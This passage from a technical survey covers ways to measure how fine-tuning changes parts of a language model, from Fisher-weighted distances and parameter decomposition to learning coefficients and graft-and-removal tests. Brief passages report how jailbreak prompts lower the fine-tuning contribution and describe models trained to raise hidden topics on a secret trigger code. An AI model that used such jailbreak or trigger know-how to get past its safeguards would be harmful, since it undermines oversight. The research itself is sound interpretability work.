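For a large model, F is too big to write down. With 67 million weights, it would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Calculating ΔᵀFΔ for one known Δ only requires finding how the outputs change along that direction. Researchers who need a general-purpose F often keep only its diagonal, which treats every weight as independent. In the example, this leaves 9 and 4, which loses most of the distinction between the two steps. The estimated output change is 0.0036 for the step (0.02, −0.03), which actually leaves the outputs unchanged, and 0.0049 for the step (0.03, 0.02).

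The off-diagonal entries also complicate dividing the total between a module and the rest of the network. Suppose that w belongs to the module and a does not. In the free step, changing w alone would give a total of 0.0018, and so would changing a alone. Changing both gives a total of zero, because the interaction term of −0.0036 cancels the two individual contributions. It would therefore be misleading to attribute half the total, or any other share, to the module. A researcher can report the total for the module's change alone, the total for the other changes alone, and the interaction between them.

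F also depends on which inputs one averages over. Computing it separately for the module's inputs and for other inputs gives two estimates, which correspond to the two KL divergences described above and have the same limits.

### Coordinates in parameter components

Parameter decomposition can describe what changed as well as how much, by writing the weight difference as a linear combination of components plus a remainder.

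Here are two changes to the matrix W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose mechanisms have strength 3 along (1, 1) and strength 1 along (1, −1):

| | Add 0.3 to all four weights | Add 0.6 to the top-left weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of weights altered | 100% | 25% |
| Strength along (1, 1) | 3 → 3.6 | 3 → 3.3 |
| Strength along (1, −1) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1.3 |
| Cross-talk, in each direction | 0 | 0.3 |

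Adding 0.3 to every weight strengthens the (1, 1) mechanism and changes nothing else. Adding 0.6 to a single weight strengthens both mechanisms and creates *cross-talk*, in which an input along one direction produces some output along the other. For example, the input (1, 1) used to give (3, 3) and now gives (3.6, 3), which is 3.3 times (1, 1) plus 0.3 times (1, −1). Measuring change by the share of altered weights would rank the single-weight change as smaller, even though it affects more mechanisms.

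Bushnaq and colleagues propose this kind of analysis as future work. They suggest projecting each training gradient onto the subcomponents, which would describe every update as a mix of strengthening, weakening or modifying existing subcomponents and creating new ones. They also suggest decomposing the weight difference from fine-tuning separately. This kind of analysis faces several obstacles.

The mechanisms of W are perpendicular to each other, so one can find each coefficient separately. Learned components generally aren't perpendicular, so one has to fit their coefficients together. Suppose two components point along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and training moves the weights by exactly (0.8, 0.6). Only the second component has changed, but projecting the change onto the first alone gives 0.8. Fitting both together gives the correct coefficients, 0 and 1. If a decomposition missed the second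 component, the fit would give the first a coefficient of 0.8, so each coefficient depends on which other components are in the list. The separate runs of the adversarial method agreed only weakly on whole subcomponents, so the coefficients could differ between runs too.

The components also span only a small part of the weight space. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues uses about 10,000 subcomponents for matrices with about 28 million weights, so a random update would have about 0.04% of its squared length in the space that the subcomponents span.

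Training updates are not random. *SOLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to compress fine-tuning updates, argues that they lie mostly along the weight matrix's principal directions, especially for low-rank adapters. That should raise the share of an update that the original mechanisms cover, but by less than one might expect, because an update can read any of the matrix's directions and write any other, whereas a component pairs each reading direction with one writing direction. A 768 × 768 matrix has 768 directions on each side, which allow 589,824 pairings, and only 768 of these match the original mechanisms. The top-left change to W, for example, uses only W's own directions, yet half of its squared length is cross-talk that neither mechanism covers.

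New mechanisms are especially easy to miss. Suppose that fine-tuning adds 0.3 · [[1, −1], [1, −1]] to W. This addition reads (1, −1) and writes along (1, 1), so its coefficients for the two old mechanisms are both zero, yet the output for the input (1, −1) changes from (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4). One could call this a new mechanism, or say that the old (1, −1) mechanism has changed what it writes. Allowing the second description makes the remainder smaller. But once a matrix's components have as many independent reading directions as the matrix has columns, changes to what they write can account for any update, so the claim that training only modified existing mechanisms would be true of every training run.

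For these reasons, a list of coefficients should come with the size of the remainder and a measurement of how much the remainder alone changes the output. Size is not enough because a remainder with only 1% of the squared length may contain the new ability, while one with 99% may be harmless.

### Fine-tuning that changes only chosen components

As of September 2026, no one seemed to have tried the proposed analysis on an ordinary fine-tuned language model. Cao and colleagues call identifying which mechanisms differ between a base model and its fine-tuned version "parameter diffing", and they too leave it for future work. They suggest combining parameter decomposition with existing methods for comparing two models' activity.

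The Goodfire post about German restricts training so that the change is easy to read. It uses the same 67-million-parameter model and decomposition as Bushnaq and colleagues. Training could change only the strengths of chosen subcomponents, so a short list of coefficients describes the entire weight difference exactly.

The researcher began with the 16 subcomponents that ranked highest for German. This worked on German but often damaged French, Spanish and Italian, as the adapters had. According to their automatically generated labels, this was because most of the 16 subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general, and only one was labeled as responding to German alone. The researcher dropped the other 15 and trained a single number, the strength of one subcomponent in the last layer's value matrix. Training flipped its sign in the more successful runs. As few as four German tokens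 were enough to raise the loss on German to the level of random guessing, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. Low-rank adapters needed 32 tokens to do the same. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but performance on Italian still got worse, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German.

The post acknowledges that the comparison in tokens favors the method, because the decomposition had already used German text. The result for the other languages is more informative. An adapter confined to the same value matrix still damaged French, Spanish and Italian, whereas restricting training to the right direction within that matrix mostly avoided the damage. This is good evidence that the subcomponent is a useful unit for describing a change, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change the weights in any direction, would produce changes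 that fit such units.

The bigsnarfdude post comes close to the proposal in a different way, by applying the adversarial method to the instruction-tuned model. But it decomposed the model's full weights, so the components mix what pretraining and fine-tuning contributed. The run stopped at step 11,800 of a planned 50,000. It also allowed only 128 subcomponents per matrix, although the MLP output matrices can have a rank of up to 5,120. Most of such a matrix has to stay in the leftover, so the post's component counts are weak evidence of what fine-tuning added.

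### How much of a response comes from fine-tuning

Other methods describe the effect of a whole weight difference without dividing it into mechanisms. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's processing of a single prompt. The method needs both the original and the fine-tuned model. At each layer, it takes the residual stream of the fine-tuned model and passes it through both versions of that layer. The original layer's output is the *pretraining component*, and the difference between the two outputs is the *fine-tuning component*. Their sum is exactly what the fine-tuned layer writes. After the last layer,

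TuCo = ‖total fine-tuning component‖ / (‖total pretraining component‖ + ‖total fine-tuning component‖),

where each total adds up the components from all layers at the prompt's last token, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of absolute values. If the totals have sizes of 2 and 8 for fine-tuning and pretraining, TuCo is 0.2.

Nuti and colleagues first checked that the fine-tuning component affects behavior. They multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer. In Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, raising it by 25% increased agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. They then compared chat prompts with excerpts from web pages in nine models. A randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time in eight of the models, but only 63% of the time in the ninth.

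TuCo was also lower for several kinds of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal to give harmful answers. In four of six models, successful jailbreak prompts had lower TuCo than failed ones in more than 80% of pairs. This fits the idea that jailbreaks work by weakening the influence of fine-tuning, though the pattern varied. For harmful requests in different languages, Llama 2 13B had the highest TuCo in English, followed by Japanese, Hungarian, and then Swahili and Malayalam, which matches the order of how much web text exists in each language. In Gemma 7B, Japanese usually scored below Swahili and Malayalam.

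Nuti and colleagues prefer this measure to a comparison of the two models' final states because fine-tuning can alter the processing inside a model without changing the next token. In one test, they prompted Llama 2 7B with a growing number of example refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, TuCo rose, but the difference between the final states at first shrank because the original model had also begun to refuse.

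TuCo can still miss internal changes because it adds up the fine-tuning components before measuring their size. If fine-tuning makes an early layer write something and a later layer erase it, the two contributions cancel. TuCo also requires both models to use the same coordinates for the residual stream. Rotating the fine-tuned model's stream would leave its answers unchanged but give the original layers inputs in the wrong coordinates, so TuCo would change even though the model's function had not. A single total for the whole model also can't show where the change is, so to apply the idea to a module, one could record the fine-tuning component separately for each layer or head.

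### Training a model to describe its weight difference

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, from which simple tools can reveal the subject. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get a fine-tuned model to describe its own changes in words. Their method, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, trains a low-rank adapter that can be added to any fine-tuned version of a given model. With the adapter, the model should answer a question about how it differs from the original.

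To train the adapter, they needed many weight differences whose meaning they already knew, so they made them. They fine-tuned a model 4,760 times, each time teaching it to bring up one topic, such as basketball, whenever the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these weight differences and tested it on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?" In a second experiment, each weight difference came from 100 invented news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. A language model scored the answers out of 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model:

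| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapter scored high even though it never received the secret code. When another model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, it scored only 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, scoring 4.66 and 4.58.

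The low scores matter more to anyone studying an unfamiliar weight difference. An adapter trained on one kind of change was almost useless for the other. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a small, uniform training set and expect larger collections to help. They also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test cases in each of five models. Finding an input that triggers a behavior may be harder than producing the behavior.

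This method describes a change but doesn't measure how far the module has changed or identify which weights are responsible. The question is also worded as if there were only one topic to report. A correct answer of "basketball" doesn't support the claim that training changed *only* one thing, because the adapter may never have learned to describe a second change.

### Comparing circuits before and after

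If the module is a circuit, one can look for it in both models and compare the parts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) does this for anchoring, the tendency of a number in a prompt to pull a later estimate towards it. For each model, it uses a gradient-based method to rank the connections between components by their estimated effect and keeps the top 5%. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared about 64 to 66% of these connections.

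That is far more than the roughly 5% that two random selections of this size would share. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66 to 71%, so instruction tuning changed the list of top connections only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one did. According to the study, overlap alone doesn't show that two circuits do the same thing, and it also tests whether a circuit found in one model works in the other. Two models can have the same connections but use them differently, and reordered neurons can do the same job through connections with different names.

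*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also keeps the top 5% of connections before and after fine-tuning. It reports that the added and deleted connections are concentrated in the middle layers, while the earliest layers barely change. Such counts are hard to interpret because the percentage is fixed. If the number of connections kept stays the same, every addition forces a deletion, so a "deleted" connection may be as strong as before but rank lower. A connection just above the cutoff can also disappear after a tiny change. Comparing each connection's estimated effect before and after fine-tuning would show how much it gained or lost.

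Overlap can also be low because a model that can't yet do a task has no working module for it. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that when a task is new to a model, the neurons that seem relevant before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that govern the task afterwards. A search before training may therefore return neurons that only appear related, and fine-tuning only those neurons can get in the way of learning.

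They solve this by predicting which neurons will matter. They fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, measure how each neuron's estimated importance responds, and extrapolate in the same direction over a range of distances. A simpler precaution when measuring change is to search for the module again after training. If the new search finds different parts, the distance the old parts moved no longer measures how far the module has changed.

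## Following a module's complexity during training

The measures so far compare a network before and after further training. Another approach looks at each saved copy of a network (a *checkpoint*) separately and measures how much its weights could vary without making its predictions worse. A module is complex in this sense if its weights could vary only a little, because many of them have to be right. Plotting this quantity over training may show when a module formed or changed its function.

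The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, is the version that applies near one trained network.

### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings near the trained weights whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. As ε goes to zero,

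V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and m is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and λ alone determines how fast the region shrinks. Here are four cases with two weights between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Low-loss region | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁² | Strip | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1/2 |
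| w₁⁴ | Wider strip | 1.26 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| (w₁w₂)² | Cross | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

The disc has a radius of √ε, so its area, πε, is proportional to ε and λ is 1. The first strip has a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. A weight that the data fix quadratically therefore adds 1/2, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. In the last row, either weight can vary freely while the other is zero, but they can't both vary freely at once. The area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Because of the logarithm, the area falls about sixfold between the two columns instead of tenfold.

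The last row also describes the earlier neuron whose weights are both zero, if its output should stay at zero. λ accounts for this constraint, but the Fisher-weighted distance does not.

A smooth, reversible change of coordinates stretches small volumes near a point by a factor that stays between two positive limits, so it can change c but not the exponent. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) credits the proof to Lau and colleagues, who introduced the local version of the coefficient. For the neuron that computes 6x, λ is 1/2 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3, because the output depends only on their product.

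### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Measuring a volume in millions of dimensions is impractical, so researchers sample settings near the trained weights w\*. They draw each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp( −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖² ),

where L is the loss, n is the number of data points, β controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss, and γ controls how strongly it favors settings close to w\*. The estimate is

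λ ≈ nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*).

The random displacements raise the loss more when the data constrain more directions. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes ordinary training steps and adds random noise to each.

Unlike the exact coefficient, the estimate depends partly on the choice of coordinates, because γ penalizes straight-line distance. For a direction in which the loss is ½μw², where μ is the curvature, the formula gives ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ) instead of 1/2. With squared error and x = 1, the 6x neuron has μ = 13 at weights 2 and 3, and μ ≈ 400 at weights 20 and 0.3. If nβ is 1 and γ is 13, this quadratic approximation gives 0.25 for the first pair of weights and 0.48 for the second, although both pairs compute the same function.

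### Attention heads that developed differently

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapts the measure to parts of a network. The *weight-refined* coefficient varies one part's weights and holds the rest fixed. The *data-refined* coefficient uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. The two can be combined.

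They studied a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, across 50,000 training steps. To find out what each head did, they mean-ablated it and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Some heads attended to the previous or current token, and two were induction heads. The rest mainly helped predict common token sequences, sometimes with gaps, so the researchers called them *multigram* heads.

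The heads' complexity curves were similar early in training and then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into the same types that the researchers had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences ended with higher values than heads that followed simple rules such as induction, but the final values alone would not have been enough to group the heads confidently.

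The two induction heads finished with nearly the same weight-refined coefficient, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Ablating that head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and syntax, which supports the idea that it had partly specialized in code. Its coefficient on code also peaked several thousand steps later than the other's. Ablating each head in turn and measuring how well the model used earlier text confirmed that the two heads had formed at different times.

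The method also helped the researchers find heads whose function changed during training. They measured the heads' complexity on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only simple sequences. Partway through training, this value began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer. The researchers suspected that these heads were losing what they had learned about simple sequences and starting to support heads in the second layer. Ablation showed that one of them handled different sequences at step 8,500 than at the end of training, when it mattered for closing brackets. Activation patching showed that a bracket-matching head in the second layer came to rely on the first-layer heads for nested brackets at about the predicted time.

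These checks did not use the coefficient, so they are good evidence that the curves contained real information about this model. The checks don't validate the coefficient's numerical values. The theory assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training, and nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer. Wang and colleagues trust only the order in which the values rank the heads.

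### How parts respond to a shift in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, extended this work with *susceptibilities*, which measure how a part's loss responds to a slight change in the mix of data. For one head and one token in its context, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov( increase in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss ),

where the covariance is taken over sampled settings of the head's weights. The researchers then subtract the head's average over all tokens. If changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make a closing bracket less likely, the result is negative, which suggests that the head supports that prediction. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

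They applied this to the same kind of two-layer model, with 3 million parameters. They made a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each layer. The first pattern explained over 95% of the variance and was similar in all heads. It mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, but it separated the known heads of the induction circuit from all the others. The same thing happened in four training runs.

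Because the first pattern treats all heads alike, the second has to divide them in some way. But eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so a match in both layers is unlikely to be luck. Still, a researcher who didn't already know the circuit might have overlooked a pattern that explained so little of the variance.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses each token's 16 susceptibilities to map token types in a model of the same size. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) looks for clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, and describes the earlier work as limited to very small language models. *Patterning* (2026) targets the local learning coefficient for intervention because it helps determine which of several equally accurate algorithms the theory favors.

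### A comparison with a known circuit in a larger model

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applied the local learning coefficient to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and other researchers have used related methods on a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) say in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that none of this large-scale work had an independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with. They used ablations and other interventions to find one in Pythia-1B, a bracket-matching circuit containing 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. They then measured all 144 parts at 154 checkpoints.

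The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Raising γ enough to prevent this made the estimate depend almost entirely on γ, so Ji, Wang and Sun instead restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely changed. Within that region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and everything other than curvature typically contributed 0.032% of the estimate. In principle, λ can detect constraints that the Fisher matrix misses, but this made little difference in this model.

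At the end of training, the parts' estimated coefficients agreed fairly well with the effects of zeroing their outputs (rank correlation 0.64). On natural text containing brackets, where the circuit had not been identified, the correlation was only 0.16.

The results for changes during training are less encouraging. Ji and colleagues compared changes in each part's total curvature with changes in the effect of removing that part, and found a median rank correlation of 0.51. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each part's removal effect with the median for all parts, so most of the agreement reflected changes across the whole model.

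They also counted each part's strongly constrained directions, which the estimated coefficient approximates when nβ is large. Changes in this count were more specific to each part. The correlation between the change in count and the change in removal effect was 0.47 for parts outside the circuit and 0.09 for parts in it. They suggest that a circuit part becomes more important by having larger effects along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't increase the count. Tracking the count would therefore have missed much of this circuit's growth.

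A one-weight example shows why importance and complexity can differ. Suppose the output is sθ plus noise with a variance of 1, and training has set θ to 1. Then λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but setting θ to zero causes a KL divergence of s²/2, which is 0.005 if s is 0.1 and 50 if s is 10. Equal complexity is also no evidence that two modules have the same function, as the two induction heads show.

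### The part has to be chosen first

The refined coefficient measures a part that someone has already picked, and researchers have mostly picked attention heads and MLPs. If a function is spread over half of one head and half of another, neither head's curve isolates it. The obvious remedy is to choose a direction or a set of directions instead, but the result then depends on the coordinates:

| Loss | First weight alone | Second weight alone | Both together |
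|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| ½(a + b)², the same loss with the axes rotated by 45 degrees | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The rotation leaves the whole network's coefficient unchanged but raises the second weight's coefficient from 0 to 1/2. A change of basis within one attention head doesn't affect the head's coefficient, because it doesn't mix the head's weights with the rest. The refined coefficient is therefore independent of coordinates only for changes that don't mix the part's weights with the others.

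The last row shows that measuring two parts separately can miss a constraint on them together. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab, where the weights a and b are both 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Something similar happened in Pythia-1B, whose eight first-layer heads can partly replace one another. Over training, the sum of the heads' individual curvatures correlated with the sum of their individual removal effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

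### Using free directions to find modules

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using the freedom in a network's weights to find the parts. They first changed the definition of the coefficient, because two networks can have equal loss while making different mistakes. Their *behavioral loss* compares outputs with those of the original network:

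L_B(θ) = average over the data of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ\*(x)‖².

This loss is zero at the trained weights θ\*, so the network is at a minimum of it even in the middle of training. They also measure the exponent at a chosen ε instead of letting ε go to zero, so that unimportant differences count as noise. For example, with the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the fourth-power term dominates when ε is well above 0.0001, and the exponent is about 1/4. When ε is well below 0.0001, the quadratic term dominates and the exponent is about 1/2. How to choose ε is an open question.

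Twice this exponent is the *effective parameter count*. The 6x neuron has two weights but an effective count of 1. The paper identifies three other sources of freedom:

- The activities in a layer can depend on one another. If one neuron's activity always equals the sum of two others', a later neuron can add any amount to its weights from those two and subtract the same amount from its weight from the first.
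- The effects of a layer's neurons on the output can depend on one another in a similar way.
- Two ReLU neurons can be active on exactly the same inputs, in which case some mixtures of the two can replace them.

The researchers propose new coordinates for each layer, called the *interaction basis*, to remove the first two kinds of freedom. This basis drops directions in which the activity never varies or has no effect on the output, and it is meant to reduce the number of interactions between neighboring layers. The researchers conjecture that a network is easier to interpret in these coordinates.

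They also argue that modular networks have more free directions. If two modules do not interact, moving one along a free direction doesn't restrict how the other can vary, so the two amounts of freedom add up. If the second module takes a value from the first as input, some changes that are harmless separately may raise the loss when combined, as with the loss (w₁w₂)² at w₁ = w₂ = 0. Singular learning theory predicts that learning favors solutions with a lower learning coefficient, so it should favor modular ones, all else being equal.

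This argument leads to a way of scoring connections between modules. A connection of strength w removes a share of freedom equal to

1 − 2 · log w / log ε.

If ε is 0.0001, a connection of strength 1 counts fully, one of strength 0.1 counts half, and one of 0.01 or less doesn't count. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore count as much as one of strength 1, whereas the normalized cut would give the pair a fifth of that weight. The researchers suggest looking for the way of dividing a network that gives the lowest total, but the formula assumes that the connections impose independent constraints of similar size, and they offer it only as a rough starting point.

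A commenter on an earlier, informal version of the argument objected that a network with one big module also has free directions, because its weights can take any values that preserve its output. The commenter added that two modules might even have less freedom, because the network has to produce particular results in two places instead of one. The reply, offered as an intuition, was that modules pass on only small summaries of what happens inside them, which should leave more of their internal details free.

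The 2024 paper makes the argument more precise but does not fully answer the objection. For example, two linear layers with four neurons each have 32 weights in total, but the function they compute depends only on the product of their two matrices. That product has 16 entries, so the effective parameter count is 16 whenever both matrices are invertible. If each matrix consists of two separate 2 × 2 blocks, the network has two modules. Its effective count is 8 if only the weights inside the blocks can vary, but 16 if the connections between the blocks can vary too. Mixing the hidden neurons and undoing the mixture in the next layer gives a tangled network that computes the same function and also has an effective count of 16.

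Modularity therefore brings no advantage in this example. The example doesn't refute the argument for ordinary networks, because ReLU neurons don't allow such free mixing, but it shows that the count has to include the connections between modules. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation holds these connections fixed and that they can't conclude modular networks have lower effective counts overall.

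### Separating two generalizations by curvature

In a small experiment, researchers used the directions that are *not* free to separate two abilities. They trained an image classifier on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a random pattern. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so recognizing either was enough to classify the picture. The classifier learned both, reaching about 95% accuracy on the combined pictures and over 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone. For the main tests, the researchers used a version trained further on the separate digits and patterns.

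They then calculated the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, separately for digits and for patterns. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most steeply. To damage pattern recognition while preserving digit recognition, they took a leading direction for patterns, removed its components along the leading directions for digits, and moved the weights along what remained.

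For example, suppose the leading direction is (0.6, 0.8) for patterns and (1, 0) for digits. Removing the part of the pattern direction that lies along the digit direction leaves (0, 0.8). A small move in that direction should harm pattern recognition and have little effect on digits. If both abilities had the same leading directions, no direction would remain after the subtraction. In the experiment, the researchers could damage either ability while largely preserving the other, which suggests that the two used at least partly separate directions.

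This version of the method requires examples that isolate each ability. The evidence for separation covers only the leading directions, and rescaling neurons changes which directions are the leading ones. Another version did not need such examples and worked on a small network trained on modular addition, but the researchers thought it was the part least likely to work in large models.

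## Testing whether a change stayed inside the module

If training can change only the weights inside a module, the claim that "training changed only this module" is true by construction. This was the case when the Goodfire researcher trained the strength of a single subcomponent. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the claim then has to mean that the changes outside the module don't affect what the network does. Researchers can test this by building networks that contain only some of the changes.

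### Four networks

The first step is to split the weight difference into the part inside the module and the rest:

Δ = Δ_in + Δ_out.

If the module is a set of weights, Δ_in equals Δ for those weights and is zero everywhere else. If the module consists of parameter components, Δ_in is the part of Δ that a joint fit assigns to them, and Δ_out includes the unexplained remainder. The researcher then measures the same behavior in four networks:

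| Network | Weights | Inside change | Outside change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | θ | No | No |
| Graft | θ + Δ_in | Yes | No |
| Removal | θ′ − Δ_in | No | Yes |
| After | θ′ | Yes | Yes |

The graft tests whether the change inside the module is enough to produce the new behavior, and the removal measures how much of that behavior the change outside the module produces alone. The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers on the task that training was meant to teach.

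| Before | Graft | Removal | After | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 | 25 | 90 | The module carries nearly all of the change |
| 20 | 85 | 88 | 90 | The module is enough, but so is the rest |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 90 | The behavior needs both parts |
| 20 | 25 | 85 | 90 | The change is mostly outside the module |

In the first row, the graft recovers 65 of the 70 points gained and the removal keeps only 5, which supports the claim. The second row has the same graft score, but the outside changes alone raise the score to 88, so a researcher who tested only the graft would wrongly draw the same conclusion.

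A score on one task can't show that the change stayed inside the module. Training might affect the bracket task only through the module but damage the model's French through other weights. The removal network should therefore match the original on a broad range of text, and the graft should match the fully trained network on the same text. Both comparisons can use the average KL divergence and its largest values.

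The researcher also has to choose the module independently of which weights changed. If they define it as "all the weights that changed", every training run passes the test, because Δ_out is zero, the graft reproduces the trained network and the removal restores the original one.

### When the two parts do not add up

It is tempting to say that the module accounts for 65/70, or 93%, of the improvement in the first row. Such a share makes sense only if the effects of the two parts add up. The *interaction* measures how far they fail to:

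interaction = after − graft − removal + before.

It is 0 in the first and last rows, −63 in the second and +60 in the third. A large negative value means the parts duplicate each other's work, and a large positive value means they depend on each other.

A single neuron can produce the positive case. Suppose its input and output weights both start at zero, training changes them to 2 and 3, and the module contains only the input weight. The graft has weights 2 and 0, the removal has 0 and 3, and both output zero. With both changes, the neuron computes 6x.

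Some interactions come only from the choice of scale. Suppose each of two parts multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 6. If the odds start at 1:4 (20% accuracy), they rise to 3:2 (60%) with either part and 9:1 (90%) with both. The interaction is −10 points in accuracy but zero in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A score close to its maximum leaves little room for a second improvement, so it helps to report the loss or log-odds as well as accuracy.

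Adding Δ_in in steps, such as a quarter at a time, can reveal more than switching it on or off, because a change doesn't always work best at full strength. Nuti and colleagues similarly rescaled the outputs that fine-tuning adds at each layer, and this improved some results on a test of general knowledge by up to 5%.

### Controls

Comparing the module with *random parts* of the network shows whether the module is unusual. One random part should have as many weights as the module, drawn from the same layers. Another should have a change of the same length as the module's. A random 0.01% of the weights accounts on average for 0.01% of the squared length of Δ, or about 1% of its length, but a module of that size could account for far more if it includes the weights that moved furthest. If a search found the module, a search should also choose the random parts, for the same reason that learned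 masks need a random-network control. For example, the researcher can shuffle the entries of Δ within each matrix and run the search again.

Tests on *unrelated tasks* show whether the graft transfers one skill or a general improvement. If training taught the model both brackets and French, grafting the bracket module should transfer only the bracket skill. Tests on *unseen inputs* show whether the module fits only the examples used to find it. These inputs should include text from another source or in another format, because a module that relies on shortcuts often passes a test on similar examples.

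*Other training runs* show whether a result holds beyond a single run. The researcher defines the module using one run, then keeps that definition and splits the weight difference of a second run in the same way. If the graft fails in the second run, the claim may still hold for the first, but it doesn't describe what this kind of training generally changes.

The last control is a *function-preserving rewrite* of the network. Suppose training moves the 6x neuron's weights from 2 and 3 to 20 and 0.3, so it still computes 6x, and the module contains only the input weight. The graft then has weights of 20 and 3 and computes 60x, while the removal has weights of 2 and 0.3 and computes 0.6x. Both look like large changes, although the networks before and after training compute the same function. Balancing each neuron's weights in both networks before subtracting prevents this error.

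Applying the same rewrite to both networks should not affect the conclusion about whether the change stayed inside the module. The conclusion holds if the module is a set of whole neurons or heads and the researcher tracks where the rewrite moves them. A module made of individual weights can fail this control because, like a mask, it may have no counterpart after a rotation.

### Grafting skills onto an earlier model

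Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues introduced the graft half of this test in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks. For each task, they trained a mask to select which weights would take their fine-tuned values, while the rest kept their pretrained values. They started with the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, then adjusted the selection over 100 steps to reduce the task's loss.

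Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, were enough to nearly match the fine-tuned model. The results are for four of the tasks, with 4,096 training examples per fine-tuning run. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, graft | Same answer | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
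| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.3% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.7% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.9% | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 81.8% | 78.0% | 86.4% | 14.8 | 1.5 |

Panigrahi and colleagues summarize this as recovering at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance. That percentage is a share of total accuracy, which includes whatever the model could do before fine-tuning. QNLI has two possible answers, so if the original model only guessed, the graft recovered 34.7 of the 38 points that fine-tuning added, or 91%. This is still a striking result for so few weights. Random sets did much worse, and so did sets of the same size chosen only by how far the weights had moved. However, no search was used to improve the random sets, so the comparison doesn't show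 how much the search contributed.

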